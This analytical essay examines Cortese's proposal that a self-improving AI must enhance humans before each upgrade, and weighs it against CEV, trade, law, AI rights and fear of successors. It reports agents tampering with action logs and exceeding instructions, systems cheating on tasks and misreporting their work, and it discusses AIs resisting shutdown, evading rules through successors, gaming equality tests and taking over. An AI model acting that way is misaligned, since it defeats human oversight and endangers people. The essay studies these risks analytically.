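Laws and agreements restrain AI only while someone enforces them, but an AI whose goals included helping people keep up with it would restrain itself. *The Maximally Distributed Intelligence Explosion* (Cortese, 2014) proposes building such an AI by making human enhancement a required step in its self-improvement.

### Cortese's proposal

Cortese starts from a "seed AI", a program that makes itself more intelligent in increments. At each increment it would design a test, something like a Turing test, to compare its intelligence with people's. It would then find a way to enhance human brains until people did about as well on the test as it did, and only then could it improve itself again. He leaves the method open and mentions neurotechnology, biotechnology and nanotechnology.

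If the AI kept to this rule, its lead could never exceed one increment. If each increment doubled its capability, machines would be at most twice as capable as people, however fast the process ran. The AI's own design would keep parallel growth stable. Otherwise, only an enforced cap could guarantee that stability.

Cortese thinks people and AI are safest when they are nearly equal in intelligence, because he roughly equates intelligence with control over the world. An agent far more intelligent than everyone else would decide what happened to them, and he thinks this danger outweighs anything the agent could do about disease or poverty. He also thinks its makers couldn't predict what it would do, since they would be building it to have ideas they can't. He concludes that superintelligence is safe only if everyone reaches it together, so that nobody is superintelligent relative to anyone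 else. Chan and colleagues similarly argue that institutions' checks on power work only while no one can vastly out-think and out-execute the others.

Near-equality also has dangers. An AI that is no more intelligent than a person can still run a million copies of itself, so the test would have to compare whole populations as well as individual minds. Cortese also warns that a superintelligence could invent weapons nobody else can conceive of, and his plan would give that ability to everyone. Equality would protect people from a single dominant AI better than from one another. Whether billions of equals could restrain one malicious person depends on whether defence is as easy as attack. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each recipient.

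Cortese adds that many superintelligent minds would give more reliable answers than one, because they would reach conclusions independently and then debate them. But if one AI designed everyone's enhancements, the enhanced minds might all share its blind spots.

### How long a round would take

The AI could improve only as often as people did, so the time needed to upgrade people would set the length of each generation. The table assumes that each generation doubles the capability of both people and AI, and that it takes 4.5 months for the AI's part (about the current doubling time of AI software) plus the time needed to upgrade people.

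| Human step | Length of a round | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5 months | just under 4 years |
| Editing emulated people at five times human speed, with ten weeks of testing | 7 months | about 6 years |
| A treatment for adults, with a year of safety monitoring | 16.5 months | about 14 years |
| Genetic enhancement of the next generation | about 30 years | about 300 years |

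Nobody knows how to double an adult's capability even once. The treatment would also have to reach everybody, because Cortese wants equality among all agents who interact. Surgeons operating on a million people a day would need 22 years to treat the world's population.

Cortese recognizes that people would improve more slowly than AI. An AI can rewrite its own code, but a person who knew exactly what to change in her brain would still need a technology to change it. People who change too fast also lose continuity with their past selves, which an AI might not mind. He proposes gradual uploading, but an uploaded person who wanted to remain herself would still have to limit how fast she changed.

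The rule gives the AI a strong reason to work on human enhancement. Nearly all the delay would come from the human step, so an AI that wanted to improve quickly would put most of its effort into enhancing humans, while companies today put in very little. But the AI would have an equally strong reason to get rid of the human step.

### A rival without the step

A single AI without the step could overtake all those that had it. Suppose that people and a restrained AI improve together, doubling every 16.5 months, and begin eight times ahead of a rival that doubles every 4.5 months. The rival would draw level in about 19 months. After that, people would fall behind the rival, though they would still be equal to the restrained AI.

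Cortese raises this problem for treaties but does not apply it to his own proposal. He argues that a law against building seed AI would be hard to enforce, because the AI might make its developers too powerful to punish. He suggests combining the law with a limited AI that watches the world for forbidden projects and stops them before they succeed. His own proposal would need the same surveillance for as long as anyone could build an unrestrained AI.

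Enhancement could make that surveillance harder. Yudkowsky (2004) warns in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* that growing computing power keeps lowering the intelligence needed to build a dangerous AI by trial and error. Cortese's plan would also raise everyone's intelligence. The enhanced majority would have to catch every such project, though they would be better at doing so.

### Whether the AI would keep the goal

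The AI would rewrite itself in every round, and each new version would need a reason to keep the human step. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2009) explains why an AI would normally protect its goals. Before changing itself, it predicts the results and judges them by its current goals. If the new version had different goals, it would spend its whole future pursuing the wrong thing by the current version's standards. An agent that loves books, for example, would refuse a modification that made it want to burn them.

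This argument applies to what an AI ultimately wants. The 2020 paper *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* discusses the theory that Omohundro and Bostrom developed. It separates final goals, which an AI values in their own right, from instrumental goals, which are only means to them. According to the paper, an AI can be expected to keep its final goal intact. An AI should drop an instrumental goal, however, if it finds a better means.

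Cortese wants the AI to treat human enhancement as a sub-goal of its own self-modification, which makes enhancement a means to that end. He reasons that a seed AI has to solve many problems before each improvement and could easily have faced more, so enhancing people might as well be one of them. But the AI must solve those other problems to improve itself, whereas it can rewrite its software without making anyone smarter. An AI intelligent enough to redesign itself would presumably recognize that difference.

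The AI would then treat the step as an obstacle to get around. Omohundro considers preventing self-improvement by blocking an AI's access to its own code or by making it feel revulsion at changing itself. He thinks both would fail, because the AI could build a separate agent to do what it couldn't do itself. In Cortese's scheme, the AI could obey the rule to the letter by leaving its own code alone, and still build a more capable AI without that rule.

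The plan therefore needs an AI that values people keeping up with it as an end in itself. Building an unrestrained successor would defeat that goal, so Omohundro's argument would then support Cortese's plan. But Cortese presents the plan as a way to avoid needing a goal that survives repeated self-modification, which he doubts anyone can build. The plan still needs one, because its rule applies between every two rounds of self-modification and so has to survive all of them. Cortese also thinks it is unethical to impose fixed values on an AI, and it is hard to see how this goal could be an exception.

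Even an AI with the right final goal might temporarily improve itself without improving humans too. If an unrestrained rival were about to overtake everyone, dealing with the rival first might be the best way to help people in the long run. Omohundro mentions a related exception to goal preservation, which he credits to Carl Shulman. In a conflict, an agent might add a desire for revenge to its goals and show this to its enemies to deter them.

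Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) raise a more basic objection in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*. They argue that an agent that abandons a goal is not being irrational. It can pursue the goal while it has it and has no reason to once it has dropped it, so it never fails to take the means to a goal it has. This is a claim about what rationality requires, and an AI that chooses actions by their predicted effect on its current goals would still tend to keep those goals. But if they are right, developers can't assume that a more rational AI will be more faithful to its goals, and would have to build that faithfulness in.

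An AI's faithfulness to its goal is useful only if the goal is the intended one, since the AI would protect a mistaken goal just as firmly. In 2004 Yudkowsky thought that keeping a goal stable was relatively straightforward in theory, and that the hard part was specifying a goal that doesn't kill everyone. In his example, an AI trained to make people smile might fill the solar system with tiny smiley faces. Omohundro notes that developers may leave a goal implicit in an algorithm, and that the AI will try to make it explicit before rewriting itself. The version it writes down might differ from what its developers intended, and the AI would then defend that version.

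### Evidence from current systems

AI systems do not yet rewrite themselves in this way, but researchers have tested whether they keep to a goal during a long task. In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike and colleagues, 2025), every agent tested drifted further from its goal in long tasks with competing goals.

Newer models are better at keeping to their assigned goals, within limits. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) had AI agents manage a simulated fund, with instructions to maximize profit. Over 30 rounds, messages and news encouraged the agents to buy environmentally friendly stocks instead. The older GPT-4o-mini drifted from that goal, while seven more recent models showed almost no drift.

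The researchers then had the newer models take over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted. Several continued its mistakes. Some identified the correct goal but failed to pursue it effectively, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably returned to it. Each system in recursive self-improvement would also take over from a weaker one. The comparison is loose, because these models inherited a record of past decisions rather than a set of goals, and they date from 2025 or earlier. Still, the experiment shows that a more capable system won't necessarily correct its predecessor's errors.

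Another of their experiments is closer to Cortese's plan. The agents had to reduce emissions for 16 or 32 rounds as an intermediate goal and then return to maximizing profit. Most newer models recognized when to switch, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B often failed to switch completely. When models took over from GPT-4o-mini in this task, many invested new money for profit but didn't sell the environmental stocks they already held. An AI that got stuck on enhancing people in this way would do little harm, far less than one that forgot to enhance them.

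An agent can also pursue its assigned task while breaking the limits on how it may do so. In the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI had told roughly 1,200 agents to work in isolation. According to Chan and colleagues, the agents coordinated on an improvised message board and tried to tamper with the records of their actions. OpenAI's agents later also exceeded their instructions on US government websites. Cortese's step is a similar limit, because it specifies what an AI must do before it may continue. These cases involved a small share of all the agents in use, but if a self-improving AI skipped the step even once, that might be enough to defeat its purpose.

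### What counts as an enhanced person

Under Cortese's plan, the AI would write the test that determines whether it may keep improving. Chan and colleagues report that current systems sometimes cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work. Even an honest AI would need a precise definition of equality, and all the obvious definitions could be satisfied in ways that nobody would want.

| Definition of success | Unwanted way to achieve it |
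|---|---|
| People and the AI get the same score | Write a test so easy that both get full marks |
| The average person equals the AI | Enhance a few people enormously and leave the rest as they are |
| Every person equals the AI | Stop counting those who refuse, or get rid of them |
| People solve problems as well as the AI does | Attach a copy of the AI to each brain and let it do the thinking |
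| People's own brains do the work | Rebuild the brains until little of the original person is left |

Developers could rule out each of these once they had thought of it. A more intelligent AI would find others, and by then it would have begun to protect its goal from correction.

People might also want to enhance more than their intelligence. Someone might prefer a better memory to faster reasoning, or more patience to either, but a goal of matching the AI would favour whatever the test measured. If the AI improved mainly at mathematics, people would have to become better at mathematics whether or not they cared about it.

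Some people would refuse enhancement. The AI could then enhance them against their will, leave them out of the comparison or stop improving. Stopping would let any one person block everyone else's progress. If the AI left people out, equality would apply only to volunteers, who would soon be far more capable than their neighbours. Cortese considers self-determination the essence of being human, so he could hardly accept forced enhancement, but he doesn't explain what should happen to people who decline.

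Pressure to keep up might be enough to make consent to enhancement doubtful. If everyone else's intelligence doubled every 16 months, a person who declined twice would have a quarter of the normal intelligence. Young children can't consent, and a child enhanced by her parents' choice might grow up wishing they had waited.

Yudkowsky's rule for human friends is that the matter is settled if someone has heard the argument and still disagrees. He writes in *What I Think, If Not Why* that his most painful memories are of people who thought they knew better and acted on his behalf. His proposal for AI nevertheless goes beyond what people say they want.

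### What people would want if they knew more

Yudkowsky introduces his proposal with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he believes the diamond is there, when it is in box B. Anyone who hands Fred box A has followed his instructions without helping him. Yudkowsky says that Fred's decision is for box A but his "volition" is for box B.

In Yudkowsky's sketch of coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), the AI would work out what everyone would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished to be and had grown up further together. It would act only where these extrapolated wishes agreed, and leave options open where they didn't. Strong wishes would count for more than weak ones, so a determined 10 per cent of humanity could outweigh a half-hearted 60 per cent. The AI would also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about.

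CEV doesn't include human enhancement as a goal, so the AI would have to work out whether people want it. It would probably find broad agreement on some forms. Few people want to lose their memory with age, and Yudkowsky mentions the gradual loss of neurons as a rule of nature he would like to reverse. Many would also want the option of becoming more intelligent. Extrapolation might strengthen that wish, since it is based on what people would want if they could think better, and people who had experienced better thinking might not want to give it up.

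Agreement that everyone should keep pace with the AI seems much less likely. Keeping pace would require large, rapid changes to people's minds, and the AI is supposed to be most cautious about active changes that people might disagree about. When a reader asked why humanity shouldn't simply improve itself, Yudkowsky replied that CEV would give people "a breathing space to grow up". He advised humanity to "Take it sloooow" after the singularity. He wanted the AI to provide something like emergency first aid and leave people to decide their own future.

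People would most likely choose whether and how fast to enhance themselves, with the AI far ahead of them. Human and machine intelligence would not grow together, but people would have less reason to mind, because the AI would be acting on their wishes. If they did mind, they could get something close to Cortese's plan, because CEV allows the AI to be replaced with a different system, including one that waits for people to catch up, if that is what humanity's extrapolated wishes favor.

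Cortese objects that no intelligent agent should decide humanity's fate, even in humanity's best interests. Yudkowsky answers that the AI would hand decisions back as people became wise enough to vote on them directly. Cortese's AI would also make a fateful decision for humanity, since it would assume from the start that everyone should become superintelligent. Under CEV, the AI would at least first work out what an imagined version of each person wants, though the real person may disagree.

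Checking the answer would be difficult. Yudkowsky considered appointing a "Last Judge", a single person who would look at the predicted future and could only approve it or stop the AI. But he expected any good future to contain something that would horrify people today, much as the America of 2000 would have horrified many Americans in 1800. A judge with an ordinary mind might reject a world of enhanced people because it was bad or merely because it was strange.

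Yudkowsky no longer recommends CEV for a first attempt. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the idea, says CEV is far too hard a goal for the first advanced AI, which should have a limited task instead. In a note added in 2023, he writes that trying CEV probably wasn't a good idea for "baseline humans" (unenhanced ones), even with a long time to think about it.

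Yudkowsky's example is a flaw that Thomas Cederborg found in Bostrom's "parliamentary model". Bostrom proposed the model for people who are unsure which of several ethical theories is right, but CEV could also use it to combine people's wishes. People would in effect bargain with one another, and if the talks failed, one of them, chosen at random, would become dictator. Suppose 1 per cent of people want to create a hell for everyone else, and that hell would be 100 times as bad as a good future would be good. A 1 per cent chance of hell would cancel out everyone else's hope of a good future, so they would concede almost anything to avoid it. Yudkowsky concludes that anyone who can't reliably spot such a flaw isn't smart enough to implement CEV, and says this may include him.

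Cortese's goal is simpler than CEV, but it depends on words such as "equal", "enhance" and "person", which are hard to define for the same reasons. People would have to define them before the first round, when they would be least able to. If Yudkowsky is right about baseline humans, some enhancement would have to come before anyone wrote the goal, during a halt like the one he and Soares propose.

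## Reasons an AI might have of its own to include people

Cortese's plan and Yudkowsky's both depend on people writing the right goal into an AI. An AI without such a goal might still include people for reasons of its own. It could spare them, leaving them alone with enough to live on. It could also trade with them, or raise them to its own level by enhancing their minds. Once people can't keep up by their own efforts, only raising them would keep human and machine intelligence growing together. People it merely spared would fall further behind as it improved. People who traded with it might become very rich, but wealth would not by itself make them more intelligent.

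### Trade with a stronger party

Suppose that in an hour an AI can make 100 computer chips or 100 loaves of bread, while a human can make 1 chip or 10 loaves. The AI is better at both, but it gives up a whole chip for every loaf it bakes, while the human gives up only a tenth of a chip. Economists call this the human's comparative advantage in bread. If she bakes for an hour and trades her 10 loaves for half a chip each, she gets 5 chips instead of the 1 she could have made. The AI would have given up 10 chips to bake those loaves itself, so it ends up 5 chips ahead.

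David Ricardo worked out this principle in the nineteenth century, and it holds however far ahead the AI is, as long as the two sides give up different amounts of one good to make another. But it covers only the choice between trading and not trading. The AI could also take the land, water and energy that keep the human alive. If it could use them to make 20 chips an hour, it would gain four times as much by taking them as by trading with her. Even if she worked for nothing, her ten loaves would save the AI only 10 chips, so no change in price would reverse this. The AI gains more by taking unless something stops it or makes it lose too much in the process.

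Ricardo's law of comparative advantage suggests that an AI could gain from trading with people even if it were better than them at every task. Yudkowsky replies in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* that the law assumes the weaker party will go on existing whether or not anyone trades with it. Horses could still pull carts after cars arrived, but their work no longer always covered the cost of their hay, and owners could send them to the glue factory.

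Yudkowsky disputes the claim that AI will leave Earth alone because the solar system has plenty of room. Earth receives about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light. An AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would give up that share of the light if it left a gap for Earth. He compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, who had $170 billion, for $77. Arnault could easily afford it, but that doesn't give him a reason to pay. Nor could anyone sell him a biscuit for $77 if he can buy one for less elsewhere.

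An AI that wanted little might not need Earth's sunlight. But if an AI escaped into the woods with one solar panel and bothered nobody, its makers would count it as a failure and build another. An AI with modest wants might also build a more ambitious AI to serve it.

Yudkowsky's argument works against the idea that people are safe because sparing them would take little of an AI's resources, but it doesn't show that an AI would gain by taking what people have at every stage. An AI that still depends on power stations and factories run by people would lose a great deal by attacking them, and that loss has to be subtracted from the 20 chips it would gain.

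The comparison also changes as the AI improves. If it becomes ten times better at everything, taking the human's resources would yield it 200 chips an hour, while her ten loaves would still save it only 10. If it becomes ten times better at making chips but no better at baking, it gives up 10 chips for each loaf it bakes, so her ten loaves save it 100. Taking still yields more, but by a factor of 2 instead of 20. People are therefore safer if AI improves unevenly and remains comparatively bad at some useful work.

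Peter Salib, a law professor, and the philosopher Simon Goldstein think trade between people and AI could last much longer than most people expect. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), they imagine an AI whose goal is to discover as many prime numbers as possible. If it is short of energy, it will maintain its own servers, because people use energy too and do the job less efficiently. It would then have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply. But if it is short of chips, it has a reason to hire people, because they don't need chips to live and every hour they spend on maintenance frees some of its computing power to look for primes. In return, it could give them something it can easily produce, such as the formula for a vaccine.

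So a lot depends on whether the AI is short of something people need to live. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that nothing guarantees it won't be. Even if an AI had spare energy and too few chips, it would try to end the shortage by building more factories, until energy or land ran short as well. People could sell it their land and raw materials, but that trade would stop once they had sold them.

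### Whether trade would pay for enhancement

Employers sometimes train their workers, so an AI that traded with people might pay to enhance them. Suppose it could double the human's output to 20 loaves an hour. At half a chip per loaf, its gain from her work would rise from 5 chips an hour to 10. If the enhancement cost 100,000 chips, it would pay for itself after 20,000 hours of work, or about ten years. A second copy of the AI that cost the same and made 100 chips an hour would pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks of continuous running. These prices are invented, but trade gives the AI a reason to enhance people only if a person is a better investment than another machine.

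Trade also depends on the two sides being different. If the AI raised the human to its own level, so that she too could make 100 chips or 100 loaves in an hour, each would give up one chip to make a loaf, and neither would gain from trading. In practice, equals can still gain by specializing or by knowing different things. But an AI that cared only about trade would have more reason to make people better at baking than to give them its own abilities.

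### Shared law

An AI that could profit by taking people's property might still refrain if others would punish it. Hanson argues in *Prefer Law to Values* that people should worry less about whether robots share their values and more about whether robots share their laws. Someone choosing a country to retire to usually looks for nearby friends, low prices and protection from theft, not for residents who share her values. Hanson thinks people would be like that retiree once robots were vastly more capable. They would have few skills to sell, but the law would protect their savings, which in such a rich world should buy a comfortable life. The robots would have to use the same law among themselves, so that they couldn't easily discard it when dealing with people.

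*Seek Peace, Not Values* says that people already use trade, contracts, law and treaties to keep the peace with strangers. These require only that each side can translate what the other says and knows what behaviour to expect.

*Might law save us from uncaring AI*, a forum post prompted by Hanson's claim, examines when such a law would hold. It treats law as a promise by a large majority to side with anyone who comes under attack. A group that wants to rob a minority has to recruit a majority before anyone reports the plot. The people it approaches also have to consider that they might be robbed next, since one successful robbery makes another easier to organize. Neither deterrent requires kindness, so both might work among AIs. People's weakness wouldn't matter much if enough powerful AIs had a stake in the law.

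This protection fails if one AI is stronger than everyone else combined, because it then has no need to recruit anyone. The gap between the leading AI and its rivals therefore matters more than the gap between AI and people, and its size depends on the speed of takeoff. If AI doubles in capability every 4.5 months, a developer with a three-month lead is about 1.6 times ahead of its nearest rival. At ten times that pace, the same lead would put it about 100 times ahead, which is probably enough to make it stronger than all the others combined. There may also be fewer independent decision-makers than there are AIs. Salib and Goldstein note that millions of copies with identical goals are best described as one decision-maker if they can coordinate.

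If the law did hold, it would support sparing people and trading with them. It could also let people pay for their own enhancement. If they reinvested everything and their investments grew as fast as the AIs' wealth, they would keep a constant share of the economy. If they spent a tenth of their wealth each year while the AIs spent nothing, the ratio of their wealth to the AIs' would halve about every six and a half years. Without enhancement, people would fall behind in capability much faster than that.

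But Hanson lists being outbid by the rich as a fear that remains even in peacetime, and people would have to compete with far richer AIs to buy land and energy. People would also need a way to turn money into intelligence, because unless they had been emulated, they might own a fortune in chips and still think no faster than before.

### Rights that make peace pay

The law doesn't currently protect AI systems from people. Salib and Goldstein point out that an AI is its developer's property, and the developer will want to shut down or retrain it if it pursues the wrong goals. An AI that can plan ahead has a reason to prevent this, perhaps by permanently disempowering people. They illustrate the conflict with the following payoffs.

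| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| **AI leaves people alone** | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

For people, an attack includes shutting the AI down or changing its goals. People and the AI face a prisoner's dilemma, like the race between AI companies, so both attack and each gets a payoff of 1,000 instead of the 3,000 each would get if neither attacked. A contract not to attack wouldn't help, because after a successful attack there might be no court left to enforce it. A law against switching AIs off wouldn't reliably help either, since people could repeal it whenever it suited them.

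Salib and Goldstein propose that AIs should be able to make contracts, own property and sue, as companies can. People and AIs could then make many small exchanges that a court could enforce. In their example, each exchange is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 exchanges each side has earned more than the 5,000 it could have got by attacking. Evidence from human conflicts fits the idea that trade encourages peace. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today, and in a randomized trial, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But these groups were far closer in power than people and a superintelligent AI would be.

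The result depends on how long both sides expect trade to last. Salib and Goldstein ignore discounting, which means counting later gains for less, and say that including it would generally just increase the number of exchanges needed. But with enough discounting, no number of exchanges would be enough. If each exchange has a chance q of being the last, the expected total from trading is 3/q, which exceeds 5,000 only if q is below 0.06 per cent. With one exchange a day, that limit is about a 20 per cent chance each year that trade will end. An AI that was sure it would stop needing people within four and a half years would do better to attack. The payoffs are only illustrative, but the sooner an AI expects to stop needing people, the less it gains from peace.

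The AI could also trade first and attack later. In the model, a player that attacks gets only the payoff in the table, as if its earlier earnings had vanished. A real AI would keep the computing power it had bought and could use it in the attack.

Salib and Goldstein's proposal to give AIs rights is meant for systems of roughly human ability, within wide margins. They accept that much more powerful AIs may need nothing from people and risk nothing by attacking. Even in their best case, each side would still have reason to attack if it expected the other to, though rights would help by showing that people intended to cooperate. They would also deny AIs the right to improve themselves, because a sudden gain in power would change the payoffs and make people's promises less credible. So their argument for peaceful trade works only while something else keeps the gap in power between AIs and people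 from growing too quickly.

Salib and Goldstein's game-theoretic argument would therefore fail if AIs became much more powerful than people, but Hanson's argument about law might still hold if many strong AIs continued to need protection from one another.

### Fear of successors

Salib argued in a 2024 paper, *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, that an AI with goals has reasons not to improve itself rapidly. People worry about building something more intelligent than themselves because they don't know how to make it share their goals. An AI that also hasn't solved this problem should have the same worry about its successor, so it might improve itself more slowly.

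In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2018), the economist Joshua Gans models a world in which the strong can take everything from the weak. An AI whose only goal is to make paperclips begins with no power, and it can gain power only by switching on a second AI that specializes in gaining it. But the second AI would want power, not paperclips. Because it would be stronger than the first AI, it would take that AI's resources along with everyone else's, and no paperclips would get made. The first AI foresees this and leaves the second one switched off. It then has to get its materials by trade, so its existence can't make people worse off.

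Gans's AI still improves by switching on AIs that do research, because he assumes that research gives them no power to take anything. If he is right, machines could keep getting more intelligent while people remained safe but fell behind. But a good enough researcher might also be able to find security flaws or design weapons. In that case, a cautious AI would have to avoid creating research successors too, and only then would its caution slow machine progress much.

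If the fear did stop AI from improving past some level, people would have time for even the slowest kinds of enhancement. Of the motives discussed here, only this one could let parallel growth continue without the AI doing anything for people.

Gans considers whether an AI could get around his result by being better than people at giving its successor the right goal. He doubts it, because an AI built to gain power could never be sure that it had enough, and might go on using resources its maker wanted for paperclips. But an AI would start with an advantage, because it might be able to copy its goals into another program, while people have to describe their values to a machine.

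The AI might also edit itself without creating a separate successor. Omohundro's argument implies that it would try to keep its goals, and Gans concedes that the danger returns if it can keep them. Small edits would be easier to check than a new design, but the risks add up. If each edit had a 99 per cent chance of leaving the goal intact, the goal would have only a 37 per cent chance of surviving a hundred edits. An AI that understood this might stop early or decide that the extra capability was worth the risk.

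An AI may not have a choice about whether to help build its successor. At present, companies decide when to build a new model, and Claude already does much of the work on its successors. If a model refused to help, its developer would probably retrain it or use another. An AI that had escaped its developer's control could refuse, but it would still face rivals.

In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist who works on game theory, uses a two-player game to ask whether companies or countries should start recursive self-improvement. He doesn't discuss whether an AI would be reluctant to continue it, but the game also fits two AIs that are each deciding whether to build a stronger successor. A player gains 1 by going ahead, but does expected damage r to both itself and the other player.

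Going ahead changes a player's own payoff by 1 − r, so a player gains from it whenever r is below 1, whatever the other player does. If both go ahead, each ends up with 1 − 2r, which is negative if r is above a half. Two AIs that estimate r to be between a half and 1 would therefore both build successors, even though by their own estimates both would do better if neither did. If they estimated r to be above 1, neither would build one.

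This restraint is less secure if one successor is enough to do all the damage. Even if r is 1.5, a player that expects the other to go ahead should do so too, since the harm will happen anyway and going ahead at least brings the benefit. Conitzer compares this to two neighbours in a house that may be highly flammable. Neither would light candles if she lived there alone, but each lights them because she expects the other to. Fear of successors would slow AI development only if the AIs could refuse to build them and trusted one another to refuse.

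### Slight kindness

An AI might also spare people because it cared about them a little. Christiano argued for this possibility in a 2023 exchange with Soares on the forum LessWrong. People kill animals when they benefit, but he thinks humanity as a whole would spend well over a millionth of its resources on giving weaker creatures what they want. An AI with a similarly faint concern for people would not kill them for almost no gain.

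By Yudkowsky's figures, an AI that collected all the Sun's energy could spare people if it cared enough to give up one part in 2.2 billion of it. Keeping their bodies alive takes far less, since eight billion people at 100 watts each use 800 gigawatts, about a two-hundred-thousandth of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Yudkowsky agrees that an AI could easily give up this much, but he and Christiano disagree about whether it would want to.

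Soares replied that human kindness came from a particular evolutionary history, which AI training doesn't repeat. An AI might care about something close to people getting what they want, and satisfy that concern without keeping actual people alive. He said even his own concern for weaker creatures isn't as simple as Christiano's argument requires. If he could cheaply give fish what they want, he would rather spend the money helping them become creatures that understand friendship. An AI that cared slightly about people might likewise turn them into something it preferred.

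Christiano is right that even a very weak concern could be enough to make an AI include people, and training on human writing gives some reason to expect an AI to have one. But Soares is also right that the concern would have to be for people as they are, which is much more specific than concern in general. Neither has evidence from an AI that could have taken everything but didn't.

Even an AI that cared only slightly about people could be willing to raise their intelligence once, by emulating them. At 20,000 chips per person and roughly a kilowatt per chip, emulating everyone alive would take about as much power as all the sunlight that reaches Earth. An AI that could leave Earth its sunlight could therefore spare this much power as well.

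Keeping people at a fixed distance behind the AI would take far more resources. If capability rises in proportion to computing power, people would need at least a seventeenth of all computing power for machines to stay no more than sixteen times ahead. That is about 130 million times what the AI would give up by leaving Earth its sunlight. An AI would have to care about people a great deal to keep them in step, whereas a slightly kind one might enhance everyone once and then let them fall behind. *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?* suggests how much better such care would be for people than trade, by comparing what they gain from trading with the world economy to what they would gain if that economy wanted above all to please them.

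Even an AI that cared this much might not know what people wanted. Conitzer compares asking people about a superintelligent AI's decisions to asking a dog whether its family should move to Japan or to Turkey. The dog can show whether it wants dinner or a walk, but it can't understand the larger choice, even after the move. A person choosing between two very different kinds of enhanced mind might be in the same position. Enhancement might help her understand the options, but she would have to accept some of it before she could judge whether she wanted it.

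### Caution about tests and stronger minds

An AI that cared nothing for people might still treat them well in case someone was testing it. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes an AI that can't rule out that its world is a simulation run to see how it behaves. It might hold back if it thought the testers would reward cooperation or shut down an AI that seized power.

If an AI would lose everything it had by failing the test, leaving Earth its sunlight would be worthwhile as long as the AI put the chance that the test was real above one in 2.2 billion. Giving people a seventeenth of its computing power would be worthwhile only if it put that chance above about 6 per cent. Caution, like slight kindness, therefore gives an AI a much stronger reason to spare people than to help them keep up with it.

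Very small probabilities are a weak basis for good behaviour, though. An AI that takes seriously a one-in-a-billion chance that testers want it to be kind should also consider testers who want it to be ruthless, and the two possibilities might cancel out. People do test AI systems for dangerous behaviour, so testers who want kindness are more likely. But a more capable AI might be better at recognizing a test, and if it became certain that its world was real, this reason for restraint would disappear.

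An AI might also include people because it expects to meet minds stronger than itself. In a 2024 paper, Bostrom suggested that powerful civilizations or AIs elsewhere in the universe may already have norms, and that a new superintelligence would be wise to respect them. The stronger mind could also be the AI's own successor. If each AI expects another to overtake it within months, each has a reason to support a rule against the strong robbing the weak. *Might law save us* applies this reasoning to minorities, each of which might be the next victim, and the same reasoning would apply to successive generations of AI.

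An AI might follow the rule of treating people as it wants stronger minds to treat it. If it only wanted to be left alone, it would have to spare people but could let them fall behind. If it wanted its successors to help it keep up, it would have to help people keep up too. The rule would then give it a selfish reason to improve people's abilities, which neither trade nor law provides. But following the rule benefits the AI only if a stronger mind finds out how it treated people and cares about it. An AI that expected its successors to share its goals, or expected never to meet a stronger mind, would have no use for the rule.

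### Enhanced people as partners or rivals

An AI with a reason to deal with people as they are might still not want them enhanced. More capable people could do more useful work, but they could also do more harm to an AI whose goals conflicted with theirs. In Gans's model, an agent that switches on another agent loses control of it if the new agent has different interests, wants the first agent's resources and is stronger. Enhanced people could meet all three conditions. An AI that refused to build a stronger successor for these reasons should also refuse to make people stronger than itself. Raising people only to its own level would still be risky, because billions of them could overpower it together.

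An AI's reason to trade with people also depends on how they are enhanced. Emulation has the best chance of keeping people close to AI, but it would also make them its most direct competitors. Salib and Goldstein's best case for trade depends on people not needing chips, which the AI in their example is short of, and an emulated person can't exist without them. A biological person with a better memory would need hardly any more of the AI's resources than before.

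However, enhancement could make the law safer for people. *Might law save us* warns that robbing a minority is easier to organize when everyone can see who belongs to it, and that separate laws for people and robots would make the division clearer. A wide range of robots and human–robot mixtures would blur it, so an AI that joined an attack on "humans" couldn't be sure where the attack would stop. This would protect everyone only if enhancement were common and varied widely. If only a few people were enhanced, they might be grouped with the robots, leaving everyone else exposed.

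People could be in most danger while catching up with AI. Salib and Goldstein's worry about self-improving AI also applies in reverse, since an AI might attack rapidly improving people while it still expected to win. Gradual enhancement that it could observe would alarm it less than a secret programme or a sudden jump. But people who improved gradually could keep up only if the AI also improved gradually.

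An AI could avoid the conflict by designing the enhancement so that people came to share its goals. Gans's first condition would then no longer hold, and the AI could safely make them as capable as it liked. It might therefore be most willing to enhance people who first let it change their goals.
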